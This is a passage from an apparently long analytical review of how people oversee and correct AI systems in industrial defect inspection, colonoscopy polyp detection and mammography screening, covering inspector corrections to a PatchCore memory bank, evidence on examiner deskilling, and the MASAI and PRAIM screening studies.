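The forecasters also had no information that the model lacked, and Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments may help people who do. Inspectors often have such information. *A Work-Centered Approach for Cyber-Physical-Social System Design* (Cabour, Ledoux and Bassetto, 2021) cites research on aerospace inspection in which up to half of the knowledge that inspectors used appeared in no written procedure. It also cites a review of automated inspection systems, none of which supported the final decision about what to do with a flawed part. A strict limit on overrides would be a bad idea in this kind of work.

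### Accepting, rejecting and redrawing

Two industrial systems published in August 2026 let inspectors make much more than small adjustments. One is in early testing with inspectors at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which makes specialised components, often in small numbers. Inspectors there used to view each photograph in an image viewer and type their verdict into a spreadsheet, which didn't record where on the part they had seen a fault.

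*From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (Szklarzewski, George and colleagues, 2026) describes new software that combines annotation, AI inference and validation. One AI model produces a heatmap of suspicious areas, and a second turns them into precise outlines. The inspector accepts, rejects or redraws each outline, then separately decides whether the part passes. The software stores accepted outlines with the inspection records, which the laboratory can later use to retrain the AI. A validation module measures how well two sets of outlines overlap, for example a trainee's and an expert's.

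Szklarzewski and colleagues had not yet measured the software's effects on inspection time, consistency or the training of new staff, so nobody knows whether inspectors perform better with it than with the spreadsheet. The plan to train the next model on accepted outlines is also risky, because if automation bias leads inspectors to accept bad outlines, that model will learn the current model's mistakes.

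Inspectors can also change the threshold at which an area of the heatmap counts as suspicious. The feedback from this is misleading, because an inspector who raises the threshold sees false alarms disappear but doesn't see the defects that the system now misses. Testing the new setting requires known defects, which are scarce. For one group of Los Alamos parts, the researchers had only 10 defective images for setting a threshold, so a single image changed the measured sensitivity by 10 percentage points.

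One solution would be to let inspectors lower a threshold freely, since they can see the extra alarms that result, but require them to get approval before raising it. If inspectors react as Dietvorst's forecasters did, this limit would not make them much less willing to use the system.

### Teaching a detector what is normal

The other system lets an inspector correct the model itself with one click and no retraining. Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari describe it in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026). They built it on PatchCore, a widely used detector that learns only from photographs of defect-free products.

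A fixed neural network divides each photograph into a grid of 784 patches and describes every patch with 1,536 numbers. PatchCore keeps about 1% of the patches from its training photographs in a memory bank, which for toothbrushes comes to 470 patches. It scores a new photograph by measuring how far each patch is from the nine most similar patches in the bank:

patch score = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₉) / 9

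image score = the highest patch score in the photograph

A patch that looks unlike anything in the bank gets a high score. The detector flags the photograph if any patch's score reaches the threshold, which the researchers set to flag about 10% of normal photographs.

When an inspector marks a flagged photograph as normal, the software adds patches from it to the bank. Later photographs with the same harmless feature then closely match patches in the bank, so their scores fall. A filter admits only patches that are further from the bank than a typical normal patch is. Without this filter, corrections made the detector significantly worse on four of the 15 kinds of product and material tested.

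The test used MVTec AD, a public collection of inspection photographs. Abbas and colleagues set aside 30% of the test photographs to measure accuracy and made corrections only on the rest. The table uses the accuracy measure from Agarwal's chest X-ray experiment, in which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. The "full bank" came from all the training photographs (60 for toothbrushes and over 200 for the other products), and the "small bank" came from ten.

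| Product | Full bank | After corrections | Small bank | After corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush | 0.826 | 0.927 | 0.732 | 0.904 |
| Metal nut | 0.900 | 0.989 | 0.677 | 0.927 |
| Zipper | 0.877 | 0.928 | 0.750 | 0.864 |
| Screw | 0.870 | 0.918 | 0.467 | 0.671 |
| Capsule | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.560 | 0.699 |
| Grid | 0.866 | 0.835 | 0.681 | 0.719 |

With a full bank, corrections significantly improved detection for the first four products, worsened it for the grid and made no significant difference for the other ten. With a small bank, they improved detection for 12 of the 15 products and closed a median of 66% of the gap to the full bank. This could be useful on a new production line with few photographs, although the detector for screws was still poor after 90 corrections.

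Inspectors could improve the detector by correcting false alarms, but not reliably by reporting missed defects. When an inspector reports a missed defect, the software deletes the five memory-bank entries closest to the photograph's most unusual patch, so that similar patches will score higher. On toothbrushes, these deletions didn't help, and all of the gain came from correcting false alarms. Adding a second memory bank for confirmed defects made the detector much worse on pills and screws.

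The inspector in these tests was also simulated and always gave the right answer, although Cabour and colleagues cite error rates of 20% to 30% for human visual inspection. The simulation used only photographs that the detector had misjudged, which requires knowing the answers in advance. The reported sessions of 13 to 20 reviews for toothbrushes and metal nuts therefore leave out the correct verdicts that a real inspector would have to check to find the wrong ones.

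### Choosing which images to review

Active learning could reduce the amount of labelling people have to do. The software selects the images whose labels are likely to improve it most, and a person labels them. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) proposes combining active learning with explanations in visual inspection, so that people train the system and also learn how it reaches its predictions.

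Abbas and colleagues compared reviewing errors in random order with reviewing those closest to the threshold first, a common form of active learning. Final accuracy did not differ significantly for any product. On metal nuts, active learning reached its best result after 4 corrections instead of 9. The order probably mattered little because most sessions continued until no errors were left. An inspector who has time for only five corrections a day might benefit more from choosing carefully which errors to review first.

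### How one wrong correction spreads

In an invented example of an inspector's mistake, a detector checks metal brackets and flags any with a score of 3 or more. Its bank has no patches with hairline cracks, so a patch that contains one is at a distance of about 5 from everything in the bank. The detector flags a cracked bracket, but the inspector mistakes the crack for a harmless scratch and marks the photograph as normal.

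The crack runs through 12 patches. The filter admits all 12 to the bank because it checks only whether a patch is unfamiliar, not whether the inspector is right. When another bracket has such a crack, each of its cracked patches has 12 close matches in the bank, all at a distance of about 1. The nine nearest therefore average about 1, and the detector passes the bracket if nothing else on it looks unusual. The heatmap uses the same distances, so it no longer highlights the crack either.

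For a shorter crack, the damage takes longer:

| Crack patches in the bank | Average of the nine nearest distances | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | Flagged |
| 3 (one wrong correction) | (3 × 1 + 6 × 5) / 9 = 3.7 | Flagged |
| 6 (two wrong corrections) | (6 × 1 + 3 × 5) / 9 = 2.3 | Passed |

Abbas and colleagues warn that mistakes are most dangerous with a small bank, because one photograph can add up to 784 patches to a bank of 78. Those patches would make up only a few per cent of a bank near its limit of 12,000. Under the scoring rule, however, nine crack patches are enough to hide a similar crack in a bank of any size.

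The inspector would probably not notice, because fewer alarms look like an improvement and nobody sees the brackets that pass. Even if someone later reported a cracked bracket, the software might not recover. It would delete the five entries nearest to the most unusual patch, which is probably no longer the crack. Even if it did delete five of the 12 crack patches, the remaining seven would keep the average at 1.9, below the threshold.

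### Safeguards for corrections

Requiring a second person to approve each correction would prevent many such mistakes. In the invented factory with 93 real alarms, an inspector who wrongly dismisses one in ten would teach the system that about nine defects are false alarms. If a second inspector made the same mistake equally often but independently, only about one would get through. The benefit would be smaller for faint defects, which both inspectors are likely to misjudge. The second inspector should judge the photograph before seeing the first inspector's verdict. Abbas and colleagues suggest considering an "escalate" option, which would let an unsure inspector avoid making a correction.

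A fixed set of test photographs can catch mistakes that both people make. After every correction, the software would test the detector on these photographs and reject any change that made it miss a known defect. It should report results separately for each type of defect, because missing all 10 cracks in a set of 200 defects would lower overall sensitivity by only 5 percentage points. The test photographs must never enter the memory bank. In the tests without the filter, the detector kept improving on the photographs used for corrections even where it was getting worse on those set aside, so an inspector who checked only the photographs used for corrections would have been misled.

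A test set can't reveal errors on types of defects it doesn't contain. In one group of Los Alamos parts, all 20 images of defective parts showed chips or inclusions, so a test set drawn from that group would not reveal that a correction had made the system pass parts with gouges.

The software should also log who made each correction, when, and which patches it added, so that a supervisor can reverse it. Deleting the added patches may not be enough, because the software discards entries at random when the bank is full. Saving a copy of the bank before each correction would solve this. Approval and testing would slow corrections down, but a correction that takes a day is still much faster than retraining, which according to Abbas and colleagues can take weeks or months in regulated factories.

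Szklarzewski and colleagues tested a check that could also help find old mistakes. They ran 19 detectors on the supposedly sound photographs used for training and picked out any that at least six flagged. Removing those photographs raised PatchCore's score on one group of parts from 0.50 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect, but lowered it on another from 0.82 to 0.72. An expert should therefore review the flagged photographs before anyone deletes them.

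### Preserving what inspectors know

To correct an AI system, inspectors must still be able to recognize defects themselves, for example by telling a crack from a scratch. *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling* (Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues, 2025) proposes ten principles for keeping that expertise in factories where AI does most of the checking. The principles draw on earlier research and on two years of workshops and interviews with companies, including car, aerospace and coatings manufacturers. They include clear roles, interpretable AI outputs, training that adapts to the user, written records of past problems, and ways to capture knowledge that inspectors find hard to put into words.

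In the proposed workflow, the AI monitors production continuously, and people examine samples when an alert appears or when they choose to look. A timeline marks every human correction next to the anomalies the system detected, so it would make a useful change log.

The evidence for the principles is uneven. Cabour's figure for unwritten knowledge supports the claim that inspectors have expertise that could be lost, and research on skill loss in other fields gives reason to worry that inspectors who rarely inspect will lose their skills. The principle that interpretable outputs build trust and expertise has weaker support, because results with heatmaps are mixed. The Los Alamos software has some of the features needed for adaptive training and shared records, but its effect on learning has not been measured. Oppermann and colleagues describe their principles as an initial sample and say that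 the interfaces still need testing in real factories.

One-click correction is also a poor way to capture inspectors' unwritten knowledge. An inspector may know that a scratch is acceptable on the back of a bracket but not beside a bolt hole. The click only labels the photograph as normal, and PatchCore compares patches regardless of their position on the part, so it may then accept the same scratch beside the hole. If the software also prompted the inspector for a short written reason, the second inspector could spot the problem before approving the correction, and a new colleague could learn the rule.

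## Colonoscopy: live alerts and the examiner's own skill

The AI systems discussed so far judged existing images. In a colonoscopy, the person who uses the AI also steers the camera. A doctor, here called the examiner, guides a thin, flexible tube through the patient's large bowel to look for small growths called polyps. One kind of polyp, the adenoma, can turn into cancer. Finding and removing adenomas early prevents many bowel cancers.

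### Boxes on live video

Detection software analyses the camera's video during the examination. Its neural network was trained on many colonoscopy images and videos in which people had marked the polyps. When something in the picture looks like a polyp, the software draws a box around it on the screen, and some systems also make a sound. This is decision support, because the examiner decides whether the marked area is a polyp and whether to remove it.

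The examiner pushes the tube to the far end of the large bowel and does most of the searching while slowly pulling it back. The bowel wall is full of folds, and a polyp behind a fold doesn't appear on the video unless the examiner moves the camera to look there. The software can help the examiner notice an overlooked polyp only if the polyp is in view.

*Integration of Endocuff-Assisted and Computer-Aided Colonoscopy*, a 2026 meta-analysis, suggests that examiners using AI can still miss adenomas hidden behind folds in the colon. An Endocuff is a cuff with soft projections that holds back the folds. When examiners used one with AI, they found adenomas in 13% more patients than with AI alone (95% confidence interval 4% to 22%).

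Hospitals judge examiners by their adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. This rate doesn't measure sensitivity, because nobody knows how many of the other patients had adenomas that the examiner missed. It also depends on the patients, since older people have more adenomas. The rate is still useful, because patients are more likely to develop bowel cancer after a colonoscopy by an examiner with a low rate.

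### More adenomas, mostly small ones

*Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues) reports pooled results from 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients, though not every trial measured every outcome.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 36.7% | 44.7% |
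| Patients with an advanced growth found | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Patients with a harmless polyp found | 28.8% | 34.0% |
| Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Share of adenomas missed | 35% | 16% |
| Time spent withdrawing the tube | 9.7 minutes | 10.3 minutes |

AI helped examiners find 0.22 more adenomas per colonoscopy, but only about 0.01 more advanced adenomas, meaning ones that are large or otherwise closer to becoming cancer, and that smaller difference could be due to chance. About 5 more patients in every 100 had a harmless polyp found, which often leads to an unnecessary removal.

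Newer analyses agree that computer-aided detection helps find adenomas in general, but disagree about whether it helps find growths that are more dangerous or harder to see. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (2026) pools 48 trials with 38,986 patients. Adenoma detection rates were 15% to 26% higher with the three systems that had the firmest evidence. Two of those systems also seemed to improve detection of sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are hard to see and can become cancerous. But according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), another analysis of 48 trials found that no system significantly improved detection of serrated lesions or advanced adenomas.

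The most recent analysis, *Artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection systems for adenomas during colonoscopy* (Fan, Li and colleagues, September 2026), covers 21 trials and nine systems. One system, DEEP², raised the adenoma detection rate by 37%, but the interval runs from 7% to 76%, so it's hard to tell whether it is better than its competitors.

Examiners who already find many adenomas have less to gain from AI. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,356 participants, which showed only that detection was no worse with AI. Detection rose significantly in one exploratory subgroup, people with a positive stool test. The extra adenomas were mostly tiny but still led to more frequent follow-up examinations.

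### Why the guidelines disagree

In March 2025, three expert panels published guidelines based on the same trials and computer model. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) panel weakly recommended AI by 13 votes to 6 (Bretthauer et al.). A panel convened with the medical journal *The BMJ* weakly recommended against its routine use, and the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation.

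The model simulated 100,000 people in their sixties for ten years after a colonoscopy. For every 10,000 people, it predicted 82 bowel cancers and 15 deaths without AI, and 71 cancers and 13 deaths with it. It also predicted that AI would lead to 635 more people in every 10,000 needing follow-up colonoscopies, about 58 for every cancer prevented. The estimates are very uncertain, ranging from 35 fewer cancers per 10,000 people to 17 more.

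The prediction also rests on the doubtful assumption that detection rates and later cancers are linked in the same way when AI raises the rate. That link comes from studies of examiners with different rates. An examiner with a high rate probably searches more thoroughly, and may also find more of the dangerous growths. If AI mainly helps examiners find tiny adenomas, the same increase in the detection rate may prevent fewer cancers.

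*Same evidence but different recommendations* (2025), an editorial, attributes the disagreement to who sat on the panels and how they interpreted these uncertainties. ESGE's panel had only clinicians. The BMJ panel also had seven methodologists and three patient partners, and it gave more weight to the burden of follow-up (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*). ESGE's panel thought that most well-informed patients would want AI, but no study had asked patients about it. AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* cites the very low certainty of the evidence on cancers and deaths.

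NICE, which advises England's National Health Service on treatments and devices, has conditionally approved six AI systems. *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) allows hospitals to use them for four years while the companies collect evidence on which polyps the systems help to find and how many cancers appear after colonoscopies. NICE will then decide whether the systems should be used routinely.

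### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

The three panels of 2025 compared colonoscopies with and without AI, but they had no evidence on whether using AI changes how well examiners perform without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), published that August, was the first study of this question.

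Four Polish centres introduced AI between late November and mid-December 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The date determined whether the AI was on or off, so the same examiners worked with it on some days and without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, comparing those from about three months before its introduction with those from about three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the examiners time to get used to the system.

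The 19 examiners had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients.

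Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patient's sex, age group and alarm symptoms, such as bleeding or weight loss, and for differences between examiners. The odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%). They also tested sedation, bowel preparation, the centre and the examiner's specialty, sex and experience, but none was significantly related to detection.

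Detection of the most serious growths did not fall. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was almost the same in both periods (0.062 and 0.063), and the examiners found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but they suggest that the examiners mainly missed less noticeable growths.

### What else had changed

The study was observational, and the introduction of AI coincided with another change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients with symptoms or previous polyps from the waiting list. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busy examiners may search less carefully, and the researchers had no records of how long each examiner spent withdrawing the tube.

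The patients differed too. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower detection, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. The age adjustment only separated patients under 60 from those 60 and older. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients, so it is impossible to tell how similar the two groups were.

The colonoscopies done with AI in the second period don't settle the matter. Examiners found adenomas in 25.3% of these 734 patients, also below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced, although that difference was not significant after adjustment. Both second-period rates could be lower because examiners were busier or patients had fewer adenomas, or equally because examiners had become less careful in steering the camera, with or without AI.

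Budzyń and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same figures. If using AI makes examiners worse on days without it, then randomised trials that alternate between the two compare AI with an artificially low baseline. Part of the gain reported in those trials would then reflect examiners' decline when working without AI.

The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female examiners and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, so the five women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Detection fell furthest at the centres with the highest starting rates, as one would expect if those rates had been partly luck.

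### A Norwegian trial finds no lasting loss

*Augmentation or erosion?* cites the Polish study as the only direct evidence that clinicians lose skill by using AI. A larger trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian examiners through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study, so the two are not entirely independent.

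The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which examiners found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. The Norwegian registry uses this measure because it doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp was an adenoma.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced examiners | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced examiners | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced examiners' gain with AI was statistically significant. For the experienced examiners, the result after AI is compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. A fall as large as Poland's is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

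The two studies don't contradict each other as much as they seem to. The Polish examiners were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once examiners stop using AI. Their measure also ignores polyps under 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish examiners missed. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

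Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. But examiners may improve over three years for many other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

### Lost skill or changed habits

An examiner with 27 years of experience is unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues think it more likely that people who get used to AI support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it.

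An eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues (2022), cited by both research groups, offers some support for a change in how examiners search. Examiners moved their eyes less when they had AI, which resembles the narrower search of the chocolate inspectors who saw boxes. But the experiment measured this effect while the AI was in use. The narrower search could explain the Polish result only if it persisted on days without AI, and nobody has tested that.

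Budzyń and colleagues also cite a mammography experiment in which readers found less when they expected AI support. The Polish examiners knew each day whether the AI was on, so a false expectation of help can't be the whole explanation. They may have taken the search less seriously on days without AI, or kept the habit of waiting for an alert box. A habit should be easier to reverse than a real loss of skill, which would fit the Norwegian results.

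### Ways to keep the skill

The Polish examiners did almost half of their colonoscopies in the second period without AI. If AI did cause the fall, alternating days with and without it was not enough to prevent it. The Norwegian results suggest that a longer break might help, but nobody has compared different schedules.

Monitoring each examiner's unaided detection rate is hard because the rate varies widely by chance in small samples. With 100 colonoscopies, an examiner whose true rate is 28% could easily record anything from 19% to 37%. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a fall from 28% to 22% would take about 800 unaided colonoscopies before the change and 800 after. The Polish examiners averaged 42 before and 34 after. A hospital could pool the results of all its examiners, but it would miss a decline in one of them.

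A better test might be to leave the software running on unaided days without showing its boxes. It could record every suspected polyp on screen, and a second doctor could later check which real ones the examiner had missed. This would measure missed polyps directly and need far fewer patients. It would not reveal polyps that the examiner never brought into view or that the software also missed.

Other software gives examiners feedback on how well they are inspecting the bowel wall. *Computer-aided quality assurance versus standard colonoscopy* (Cold, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reviews randomised trials of these systems. Such feedback could train examiners in camera work, which the boxes don't address, if the improvement lasts after the feedback stops.

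ESGE has published a training curriculum for the use of AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest explanations and "cognitive forcing", which means making people think for themselves before they accept a machine's answer. In a colonoscopy, the software might delay each alert box by a second or two so that the examiner can see the polyp first. They leave testing such measures to future research.

The less experienced Norwegians did not get worse after using AI, but they were not complete beginners, since each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that examiners who trained with AI from the start performed better later. They studied only six people, so the result may reflect who happened to be in each group. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving AI to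 trainees first, since trainees gain the most from it.

### What an override is worth

The right to overrule an AI system protects patients from its misses only if the examiner can still find what it overlooks. A working AI can hide the loss of that ability. Suppose 100 adenomas come into view, the AI marks 85, and the examiner accepts every correct mark. The examiner could find 65% of the adenomas without help, and finds the same share of the 15 that the AI leaves unmarked. Now suppose the examiner's unaided detection falls by a fifth, to 52%, a relative drop like the one in Poland.

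| | Missed with AI | Missed without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Original skill | 5 | 35 |
| Reduced skill | 7 | 48 |

The hospital would see only 2 extra misses with the AI on, too few to notice in routine statistics, compared with 13 with it off. A hospital that measured only its AI-assisted results might conclude that its examiners were excellent and let the system do more by itself, even though the examiners had become less able to catch the system's mistakes.

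Some patients already depend on the examiner's unaided skill. NICE's approval does not cover people with inflammatory bowel disease or Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer. Most trials left these patients out, and their bowels may look different or contain other types of polyps, so it's uncertain whether the AI works as well for them. A doctor who uses AI for most examinations may still have to examine these patients without it.

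## Mammography screening: AI decides how many people read each scan

In European breast screening, two people usually examine every scan, so an AI system could save a lot of work by picking out the scans that need only one. Two large studies, from Sweden and Germany, together cover more than 560,000 women. Screening with AI detected more cancers in both, but only the Swedish study used the AI's score to reduce the number of readers.

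Screening programmes invite healthy women for a mammogram every one and a half to three years. In double reading, two radiologists judge each mammogram, and in doubtful cases a consensus meeting can decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. European guidelines recommend double reading, but staff shortages make it hard to sustain in several countries, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026). In Germany, the two readers judge independently, but in Malmö, where radiologists read the Swedish trial's scans, the second reader sees the first reader's verdict and may be influenced by it.

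The second reading finds few extra cancers for the work it takes. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about every 2,300 second readings.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

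An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. About 30% of cancers in screened women are interval cancers, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Some grew after the mammogram, some were invisible on it, and readers overlooked others. Lång and colleagues report that 20% to 30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram, so better reading alone could probably prevent only a minority of them.

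Interval cancers are a stricter test of screening than the number of cancers it finds, because a programme can raise that number by finding harmless tumours. Interval cancers usually cause symptoms and tend to be aggressive. Kristina Lång, the Swedish trial's principal investigator, says in The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* that researchers use interval cancers as a substitute for breast cancer deaths, which take much longer to evaluate.

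### How the Swedish trial divided the scans

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Of the women who came for screening, 0.2% opted out. After the radiographer had taken each scan, a computer assigned it to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading, so neither the woman nor the radiographer knew her group. The 16 radiologists knew which group each scan belonged to, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read.

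An AI system called Transpara gave each scan in the AI group a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Scans that the software failed to analyse went to ordinary double reading. A reader could also send any doubtful case, even one with a low score, to a consensus meeting for a second opinion.

Readers saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas, but readers had instructions to examine the scan first and turn the marks on at the end.

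Lång and colleagues broke down the results by score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group:

| AI score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,100 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The software gave no score for another 306 women, none of whom had a cancer found at screening.

The table is good evidence for concentrating second readings on scans that score 10, but it counts only cancers that readers found. If a cancer got a low score and the single reader missed it, it would appear later as an interval cancer. In earlier research with the same version of the software, only 45% of interval cancers had scored 10, so this triage would have given more than half of them a single reader.

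Lång and colleagues showed readers the scores to take advantage of the bias this introduces. They expected readers to raise fewer false alarms on scans scored as low-risk and to miss fewer cancers on those scored as high-risk. The experiments with planted errors treated the same kind of influence as a danger.

The readers used their own judgment about whom to recall. They were instructed to recall every woman whose scan the AI rated among the riskiest 1% or so, except for obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 39% of these women.

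### More cancers from fewer readings

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the detection results for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added the results on interval cancers, sensitivity and specificity.

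| | Double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| False alarms | 765 | 772 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and did 44% fewer readings. The saving in working time is less certain because nobody measured it. A single reader who also has to check the AI's marks may take longer per scan.

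The gain in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women, just short of statistical significance, and grew to 29% by the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the AI and trusted it more as recalled women turned out to have cancer. Chance could also explain the increase.

### What non-inferiority means here

The trial mainly tested whether using fewer readers led to more interval cancers. It was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. Lång and colleagues set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, after weighing this harm against the work saved. The trial would pass only if the whole confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates between the two groups was below 1.20.

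Gommers and colleagues found that the interval cancer rate with AI-supported reading was 0.88 times the rate with double reading (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). If 176 per 100,000 women have interval cancers after double reading, the number with AI-supported reading could be between about 62 lower and 32 higher. The trial met its non-inferiority margin, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%.

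The trial therefore rules out an increase of 20% or more, but it doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. The 12% drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a true reduction of that size would require roughly 590,000 women in each group, about eleven times as many as MASAI had.

Some accounts blur this distinction. The Straits Times' headline credits AI with catching aggressive cancers earlier, and the article says women in the AI group were less likely to be diagnosed later with aggressive subtypes. The AI group did have fewer interval cancers of the generally more aggressive types (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues report this comparison only descriptively. A rough confidence interval for the ratio is 0.49 to 1.08, so chance could explain this difference too. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a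 2026 position paper, correctly calls the overall drop in interval cancers nonsignificant.

Sensitivity did rise significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, which might seem to prove that AI-supported reading missed fewer cancers. But sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without:

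AI-supported reading: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

Double reading: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Most of the rise in sensitivity therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and how much it helps patients depends on whether those cancers needed treatment.

### Tags and alerts in Germany

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues tested a different design in the German screening programme. Their PRAIM study covered 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

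Two radiologists still read every scan in PRAIM. The software tagged 57% of scans as normal, and readers could see the tag in their worklist before opening the scan. It also classed about 1.5% as highly suspicious but did not show readers this label at first. If a reader judged one of these scans normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the reader had to decide whether to change the verdict. The table shows what happened with these alerts among the 260,739 women whose scans at least one reader reported using the software.

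| Step | Scans |
|---|---|
| The software classed the scan as highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A reader passed the scan and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| The reader accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The woman had a recall | 541 |
| Doctors confirmed cancer | 204 |

About one in 11 alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. Readers rejected slightly more than half of the alerts, and it will take years of follow-up to learn how many of the women with rejected alerts had cancer.

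Eisemann and colleagues probably overstate the effect of the alerts when they say that readers would otherwise have missed all 204 cancers. In independent double reading, a scan goes to the consensus meeting if either reader finds it suspicious, so the second reader might have caught some of these cancers without an alert.

Alerts like these are a practical way to let readers judge a scan before seeing the AI's answer, interrupting them only when the two seriously disagree. Readers took a median of 99 seconds on scans in the highly suspicious group, which are rare, compared with 30 seconds on scans without a tag or alert.

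The "normal" tag is riskier because readers see it before they judge. Radiologists using the software found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged normal (0.13 per 1,000). Where neither reader used the software, radiologists found 25 among 107,164 (0.23 per 1,000). At the higher rate, the AI group would have found about 16 more cancers. The comparison is unadjusted and only borderline significant, but the difference is what one would expect if the tag made readers less careful. The difference could also arise if readers who noticed something suspicious on a "normal" scan switched to their usual software before reporting it. Even if the loss is real, it is much smaller than the number of cancers found after alerts.

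### Correcting for the readers' choices

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software, and some based that choice on the AI's tag. They read scans tagged "normal" quickly in the AI software, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the AI software lacked some features for examining suspicious scans. The group read without AI therefore included a higher proportion of cancers than it would have under random assignment.

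This can badly distort the comparison. Suppose AI makes no difference to detection, but readers use it for 80% of the scans tagged normal and only 40% of the others.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 4,800 scans, no cancers | 1,200 scans, no cancers |
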